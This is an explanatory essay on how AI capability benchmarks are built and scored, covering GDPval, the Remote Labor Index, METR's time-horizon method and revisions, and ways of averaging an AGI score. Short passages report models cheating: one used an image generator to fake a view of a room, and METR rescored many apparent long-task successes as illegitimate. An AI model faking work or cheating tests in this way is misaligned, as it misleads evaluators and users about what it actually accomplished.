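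GDPval's best human-judged score rose from 47.6% to 74.1%, set by GPT-5.2 Pro, in under three months. Most later comparisons use GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models' outputs with each other rather than with a human's. The resulting Elo ratings measure models only relative to one another, so they cannot show how often a model matches a professional.

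Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA may not be comparable either. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1,890 in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1,861 for the newer Claude Opus 5 on version 2, but the lower number doesn't mean that the newer model is worse. Within version 2, Opus 5 led Fable 5 by over 100 points, which means winning about 64% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

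Replacing human judges can also inflate a score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and set its threshold to match people's average verdict on four older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a view of a room, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which suggests that GDPval-AA is more useful for ranking models than for measuring how good they are.

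### Which work the scores describe

Patwardhan and colleagues defend their sample as broad. It includes occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year, and experts rated the tasks about 4.4 out of 5 for how well they represent the job. They also call the benchmark a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work. The 220 judged tasks involve 26 of 41 general work activities in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, but only 208 of 1,470 specific duties.

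Mazeika and colleagues think O\*NET's activities are too vague to demonstrate breadth, since nearly every job includes something like reading material to decide what to do. They defend their own sample on the grounds that its projects come from real transactions and match a random sample of 275 Upwork jobs in length. For content, they compared their sample with Upwork's list of categories, and they concede in an appendix that the actual jobs lean more towards software. Agents were already fairly good at software, so a sample that matched the actual mix of jobs would probably have given higher scores.

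GDPval's results can reasonably be extended to other well-specified computer tasks in its 44 occupations, but not to the occupations as a whole. Registered nurses earn 11% of the wages in the sample, and a high score on their paperwork is not evidence about their work at the bedside. The results also depend on clear instructions. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data.

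The Remote Labor Index results apply to complete freelance projects that one person can do alone and an evaluator can inspect on a screen, but not to most writing. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people on the work the index leaves out.

A third sample suggests how much the choice of tasks can matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2, which had matched professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects.

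## METR's time horizon: success threshold, task weights and human timings

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both report a share of tasks, and a two-hour task counts as much as a fifty-hour one in each headline score. The evaluation group METR instead reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

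The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first hires skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. If it has no reliable times, someone estimates the length. The agent then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

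*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2 for any *β*, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

For Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and the published horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6. On a three-hour task, (3/12)^0.6 is 0.44, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.44, or 70%. On a 24-hour task it is 40%.

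An agent's 50% chance of success at its time horizon partly reflects which tasks it can do at all. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### 50% or 80%

Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

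*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% success threshold, the bracketed term is 1/4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/*β*) times the 80% horizon. That factor is 2 when *β* is 2, 4 when *β* is 1, and about 10 when *β* is 0.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.8 |
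| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10 | 0.6 |

METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and those for GPT-5 come from METR's report on that model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is 76 minutes after a correction, described below, that raised it by 9%. METR changed its tasks and fitting between these estimates, so the ratios are only roughly comparable.

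If an agent had the same risk of failing in every minute of human work, its 50% time horizon would be about 3 times its 80% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses this constant-risk model, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet much better than Opus 4.6.

METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, which would keep the ratio roughly constant. The ratio widens across these three models, but part of the widening may come from the fitted curve. In March, METR (2026) analysed its own modelling choices and found that the logistic fit is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, but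 its headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better.

The success threshold can also change which model leads. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend even more on the method. The formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, but that figure is too unreliable to take seriously.

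### Task families

The suite has about 230 tasks, grouped by similarity into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks. METR weights each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a family of one. If all tasks had equal weight, it would count 16 times as much.

Suppose an agent passes all 16 tasks in one family and fails four other tasks, each the only one in its family. Its success rate is 80% if tasks count equally, 20% if families count equally, and 50% under METR's square-root rule. This rule is a compromise between the two ways of averaging Gato's scores, by task and by environment.

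METR found that dropping the family weights changed the horizons by less than 10%. The largest family contains under a tenth of METR's tasks, whereas DeepMind Lab contained 43% of Gato's.

METR computes confidence intervals by resampling task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The intervals therefore reflect variation in which tasks were included as well as random variation between attempts, which is one reason they are so wide.

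### Whose hours

The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and they start with no knowledge of the project. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A project's maintainers, who already know the code, would usually be quicker, and METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs.

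Using maintainers' times instead of testers' could change the measured time horizon a lot. If maintainers needed a fifth of the testers' time on every task, Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from 12 hours to 2 hours 24 minutes, with no change in what it can do. That ratio is hypothetical, and the real one surely varies between tasks.

METR also introduces a bias in the opposite direction by averaging only successful human attempts, much as ARC Prize takes its median only among people who finish a level. People who fail have often found the task harder, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

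Human timings of individual tasks are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths people estimated without a timed attempt are within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the noise, but few of the longest tasks have any timed attempts.

### The revision of January 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of 53 others, mostly because a task had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, and estimated the rest.

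| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The later GPT-4 had a much longer time horizon than the earlier one on the old suite, but the two are level on the new suite. The interval for Opus 4.5 shrank from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729, though its upper end is still about four times its lower end.

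METR changed its harness at the same time. On the old tasks alone, the new harness lowered GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes most of the revision's effect to the change in tasks and to chance variation in the runs. It also says that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and that the new ones probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

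### Twelve hours, recalculated

METR tested its own methods on Opus 4.6 because the model was closest to the top of the suite, so its estimate depended most on modelling choices. METR had first published a horizon of about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and lowered it to 12 after finding that a penalty meant to stabilize the fitted curves had mistakenly made them too shallow.

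The table gives the other estimates. Those marked "about" in the rows for a shared slope and for private tasks were calculated from METR's percentage changes.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
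| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The shared slope deserves more attention because it predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's standard method did. It also makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where the agent has to optimize something. Opus 4.6 did much better on these than Opus 4.5. A model might have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. A handful of the 34 public tasks, out of 228 tasks in total, is therefore enough to change the headline time horizon by about 40%.

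The tasks with the longest recorded times include many whose times are overestimates, so an agent that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did. To correct for this selection effect, METR added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain and cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

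Most of METR's alternative analyses lower the 50% horizon, and many raise the 80% horizon. Nearly all give estimates for Opus 4.6 inside the published interval, but this is a weak test because the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator required safeguards for models with a 50% horizon of at least eight hours, Opus 4.6 would be covered under METR's standard fit but not under a fit that used only METR's private tasks.

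### The trend is steadier than the level

Multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every model's horizon by that number. On a logarithmic chart, this shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Whether to time contractors or maintainers therefore matters a great deal for a single model's horizon but much less for the growth rate.

In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Other errors don't affect all models equally. METR found that noise in the task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower only the newest points and flatten the end of the trend line. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled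 people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time, but the available data cannot test this.

Changing the period matters more than either. The last column below converts the new suite's doubling times into growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
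| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

In the first row, METR had to keep the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Kwa and colleagues reported a long-run doubling time of seven months, but they already suspected that growth had sped up since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is closer to the later rate.

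An error in the level of the time horizon can also be expressed as a shift in the trend's dates. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes rather than 12 hours, then with a doubling time of 131 days, the trend reached 12 hours about three months later than METR's chart suggests. That is a small correction to a forecast of when agents will do month-long projects, but it could change whether a given model meets a safety threshold and needs safeguards.

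*How to game the METR plot* argues that the trend is close to automatic, because once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves even one more task will tend to continue the line, and METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. The argument about the logistic curve seems overstated. METR also tried methods that assume no particular curve, and across all the reasonable alternatives recent 50% horizons fell by at most 35%, far too little to cancel a rise from minutes to hours. The complaint about thin data is harder to dismiss, as the RE-Bench tasks show.

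Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the use of human time as a scale of difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they did not assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizon between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 may have required relatively little improvement in ability. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to linear on the logarithmic scale, so later growth is less affected.

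### Above 16 hours

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite had no task longer than 30 hours. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts a 37% success rate at that length, so METR had no tasks long enough to show the model's success rate falling towards zero.

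In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, counted only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Whether its time horizon was nearer 10 hours or 60 depended largely on the rest. Cheating adds further doubt, since Metavert says METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. METR reviews suspicious runs and rescores them, so cheating inflates a horizon only when reviewers miss it.

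METR published a longer suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures agree with the older estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. At that doubling rate, the horizon would have reached about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the newest horizons depend even more on judgments of how long a person would have taken.

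Cotra doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. An hour of debugging is hard to split between people because each step depends on the last. But a month-long project can usually be divided into smaller tasks, and an agent that can reliably do those may be able to complete the project. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

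### Horizons on real work

METR's original suite contains self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, where reinforcement learning is most effective. The November update adds tasks that need judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

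Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues against using METR's chart to predict what AI can do at work. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the companies. Faisal gives the 80% horizons on these tasks as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. METR did not measure these longer horizons; Naam derived them from the models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, so an error in that conversion could also widen the gap.

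METR's own page had already warned against the interpretation Naam criticizes, saying that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* adds that one of the original paper's authors has answered critics of the method and maintains that the central findings hold. These replies defend the score as a measure of one kind of task but concede most of Naam's point about other kinds. Many people who share the chart ignore this distinction, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that their posts often imply AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

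The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the gap as well. Suppose the curve for Opus 4.6 were exactly right, but 15% of real assignments failed for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing file or permission. Its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. Its 80% horizon would fall from 70 minutes to 7 minutes, because it would have to succeed on 94% of the feasible assignments to succeed on 80% of all of them. A small share of impossible assignments could therefore explain much of a gap like the one Naam found, unless the companies' figures already allow for them.

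## The AGI score: equal weights and whether strengths offset weaknesses

The AGI score is meant to cover human thinking as a whole, whereas METR's time horizon mostly describes software work and ARC-AGI-3 uses one family of puzzles. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its scale runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

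### Ten domains at 10% each

The ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it over decades by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. The table shows how much of each domain the two models mastered.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
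| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn and retain new information, such as the plot of a film the user showed the model last weekend. Retrieval is the ability to recall stored knowledge quickly and without making things up.

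Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally "to prioritize breadth", but concede that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 averages 97% on the first three domains in the table, which draw heavily on training data, and 40% on the other seven. It would score 74% if each of the first three counted for 20% and the other seven split the rest equally, and 48.5% if each of the first three counted for 5%. Some other indices derive their weights from data, but the AGI score's weights are a judgment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that CHC theory supplies a structure that the score's developers cannot revise, but that the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining domains remain at their discretion.

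The grading also involves judgment. The AGI score is based on a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to issue their own estimates. They award credit in whole points, so a zero does not always mean total failure. For example, GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in one test, which is a poor result but well short of failing every question.

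The upper baseline, a score of 100%, represents an ideal person who has mastered every tested area. A typical graduate would probably score lower, much as typical players score below 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is weak evidence about current models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived. It found strong results on several benchmarks but concluded that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the proposed dimensions.

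Adam Khoja, who helped write the AGI definition, forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja said that confidence in that forecast had grown after seeing newer models.

### When a strength offsets a weakness

An average is fully compensatory, meaning that a gain in mathematics offsets an equal loss in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, because a system with perfect scores in nine domains and no long-term storage would score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia. The problem shrinks near the top of the scale. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system that scores 95% has lost only five, so even its weakest domain must be at 50% or more.

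Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average is the wrong summary because general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. Fourati replaces it with the generalized mean, a family of averages with one adjustable exponent, *p*:

*M_p* = ((*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores, which the Human Development Index has used instead of the arithmetic mean since 2010. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score in the profile.

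The exponent *p* determines how much a gain in one domain offsets a loss in another. GPT-5 scores 30% in speed and 100% in mathematics. Under the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in speed offsets a one-point loss in mathematics. If GPT-5's zero is excluded, the same gain offsets a loss of about 3.3 points under the geometric mean and about 11 under the harmonic mean. A system with the same score in every domain gets that score whatever the value of *p*, so the choice of *p* matters only for uneven profiles like those of the two GPT models.

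GPT-5 scores zero in long-term storage, so the geometric mean of its profile is zero. The harmonic mean is undefined because it would require dividing by zero, but it approaches zero as the storage score does. The first column of figures below is for GPT-5's published profile, and the other columns change only the treatment of storage.

| Mean | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% | Storage merged with retrieval | Storage left out |
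|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 57% | 57% | 60% | 61% | 63% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0% | 9% | 49% | 46% | 53% |

A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth and reports 16% for GPT-5. Fourati starts from a total score of 58%, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 57%, and their profile would give 15%. The floor is arbitrary, and each tenfold cut in it lowers the geometric mean of this profile by about a fifth. Fourati's formula is written for scores from 0 to 100, but the reported 16% matches a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-100 scale, the same floor represents a hundredth as much ability, and GPT-5 would get about 10%.

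Fourati's preferred summary avoids choosing one exponent. It averages the generalized mean over every *p* from −1 to 1:

area score = ½ ∫ *M_p* d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. This measure depends much less on the floor, since GPT-5 would still score about 22% with exact zeros. It is still strict, because an exact zero in any domain makes *M_p* zero for the whole negative half of the range, so the area score cannot exceed half of the ordinary average. The system with amnesia that averages 90% would score about 36%.

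Fourati defends the area score by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results, about 10% and 18% in two configurations, than its average score is. This is weak evidence because ARC-AGI-2 is mainly a reasoning test. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 70%, and there is no particular reason to expect a result on one such test to equal a summary of ten domains.

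### What a strict mean hides

GPT-4 has four zeros in its profile and GPT-5 has one. Reasoning rose from 0% to 70% between the two models and auditory processing from 0% to 60%, but both models have a geometric mean of zero because a single zero is enough to produce one, unless the calculation sets a minimum score above zero. Fourati agrees that the strictest means are "excessively punitive" and offers the area score as a compromise.

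The area score can still jump sharply when a single ability improves. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on long-term storage. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its area score would rise to about 54%, a larger gain than from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That would be reasonable if missing storage severely limited every other ability. Fourati argues that it does, because mental abilities depend on one another and a complex system is limited by its weakest part. Khoja and Hiscott also describe a system as "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", although their forecast uses an ordinary average.

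The results on paid work suggest a looser connection. GPT-5 has no long-term storage, yet it matched or beat professionals in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with a generality of zero. But GDPval's tasks came with all the necessary files, so they hardly tested whether a model could learn a job over several months. A zero in storage probably rules out some kinds of work and barely affects others, and a single exponent can't represent both effects.

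The choice of domains is a bigger problem for strict means, such as the geometric mean, than for the ordinary average. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0% only because long-term storage counts as a separate domain. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists "long-term storage and retrieval" as one broad ability in CHC theory. Merging the storage and retrieval domains, with equal weight on each, would give GPT-5 20% for long-term memory and raise its geometric mean to 54%. Its ordinary average would rise by only 4 points.

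*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also bases a generality score on CHC theory, but it keeps only five domains and evaluates memory and speed separately. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left out their three memory domains and speed, GPT-5's average would have been 77%.

A finer division lowers the score. Fourati also applied the geometric mean inside each domain. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. With the geometric mean, its reasoning score drops to 19% if the subskills keep their weights and 5.5% if they count equally. Fourati concludes that even the area score of 24% is optimistic. Another reading is that almost any system, and probably many people, will have a zero somewhere if an evaluator divides abilities finely enough.

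Google DeepMind's proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by not computing a total. It lists ten faculties that only partly overlap with Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. They include attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), but mathematics and speed are not separate faculties. For each faculty, it would report the percentage of adults the system outperforms, based on a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system below the median in even one faculty would have a significant weakness, however well it did on the others. This is as strict as taking the minimum, but readers can see which faculty is responsible and judge whether it matters. The proposal still needs tests, since Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing ones for attention, learning,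 metacognition and social cognition.

### Whether workarounds count

GPT-5's zero for storage also reflects a decision about what a model may use. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. A developer can give a model a very long record of earlier work, so that it uses working memory in place of long-term storage, and a search engine can make up for unreliable recall. They argue that such workarounds give "a brittle illusion of general capability", because long records take a lot of computation to process and become impractical for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

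One online critic objected that the storage tests ruled out external tools, which made a zero almost inevitable. The critic could find no principle separating a workaround from a genuine ability. GPT-5 was allowed to write out its reasoning before answering, which arguably uses skill with language to compensate for weakness in logic. The critic argued that inefficiency doesn't mark something as a workaround, since training a language model is itself an inefficient way to produce intelligence. The critic also imagined an AI made of parts that are stupid alone and clever together. Testing it with some of the parts switched off would wrongly suggest that it was not general.

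The critic is right that the distinction is hard to make, but the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is real if the workaround fails on longer tasks. A fairer test might set tasks that require weeks of learning and let the system use whatever tools it normally has. Burnell and colleagues similarly recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. They admit that a memory test then becomes a search test if the system can look up the answers. The people it is compared with should therefore get the same tools.

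ARC Prize faced the same question and decided to publish scores both with and without the memory features that companies build for their models. Counting such features would add at most ten points to the AGI score. If tools had earned GPT-5 full marks for storage, its average would have risen from 57% to 67%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 61%.

### Capability and generality

Each of these means rises when a system gets better overall as well as when its scores become more even, so it is not clear that any of them measures generality. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates capability from generality. Capability is how difficult a task an agent can do, and generality is how consistently it succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty. By these definitions, a chess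 program is more capable than a simple assistant that does every easy task and no hard ones, but less general.

Two hypothetical systems attempt nine tasks, with an easy, a medium and a hard task in each of three subjects. System A solves every task in two subjects and none in the third. System B solves only the easy and medium tasks in each subject.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
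| System A | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| System B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |

B is the more general system because it fails only when tasks become too hard for it, whereas A fails a third of the tasks at every difficulty level, including the easy ones. B also has the higher geometric mean if the evaluator groups the tasks by subject, with 67% against zero for A. If the evaluator groups them by difficulty instead, A scores 67% and B scores zero. Measuring how even a system's scores are is therefore not enough, because the result depends on how the evaluator groups the tasks.

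Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's average success, *ψ*, against difficulty, *h*, and define capability as the area under that curve:

capability = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

If each level of difficulty is one unit wide, A and B both have a capability of 2. Generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread. It is highest when the curve stays at 100% up to some difficulty and then drops straight to zero, as B's does. Neither measure requires an evaluator to sort tasks into subjects or compare the agent with a population.

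In one comparison, on puzzles about finding the next letter in a series, a human had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program. In another, simple learning programs had about the same capability as a group of people but higher generality. That result covers only one narrow set of tasks, so it does not show that the programs were more general in the everyday sense.

METR's curves can be read similarly, using human working time to measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that, for a smooth curve, the point where success drops away reflects capability, and a steeper drop reflects greater generality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon grew from 55 minutes to 12 hours, while the implied slope fell from 1.4 to 0.6. On this reading, the newer model was far more capable but less general, though METR's two estimates are not fully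 comparable.

This approach requires choosing a measure of difficulty instead of choosing subjects. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest judging difficulty either from the task itself, such as the memory it needs, or from how many other agents solve it. By human standards, recalling yesterday's conversation is easy and calculus is hard, so GPT-5 is less general because it fails easy tasks while solving hard ones. If difficulty depended on how many language models of 2025 could solve a task, recalling the conversation might be among the hardest tasks, and failing it would hardly lower GPT-5's generality.

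### Weighting every possible environment

A more radical way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this in 2007 as a definition of universal intelligence. An environment, in their sense, is any computable process that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so it could be a game, a maze or a market. An agent's intelligence is its expected total reward in every such environment, weighted by the environment's simplicity:

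Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over all environments *μ*. *V* is agent *π*'s expected reward in an environment, scaled to be at most 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but every environment has some weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case.

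The definition covers every environment rather than a chosen pool of tasks, and it has no human baseline or pass mark. Its weights follow from a preference for simplicity, the same one that leads scientists to favour the simplest theory that fits the facts. But the length of the program that describes an environment, and therefore the environment's weight, depends on the language the program is written in, or more formally on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose agent A earns full reward in one environment and nothing in a second, and agent B does the reverse. If the first environment takes 2 bits to describe on one machine and the second takes 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so A leads on these two environments by 8 to 1. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, B leads by the same ratio.

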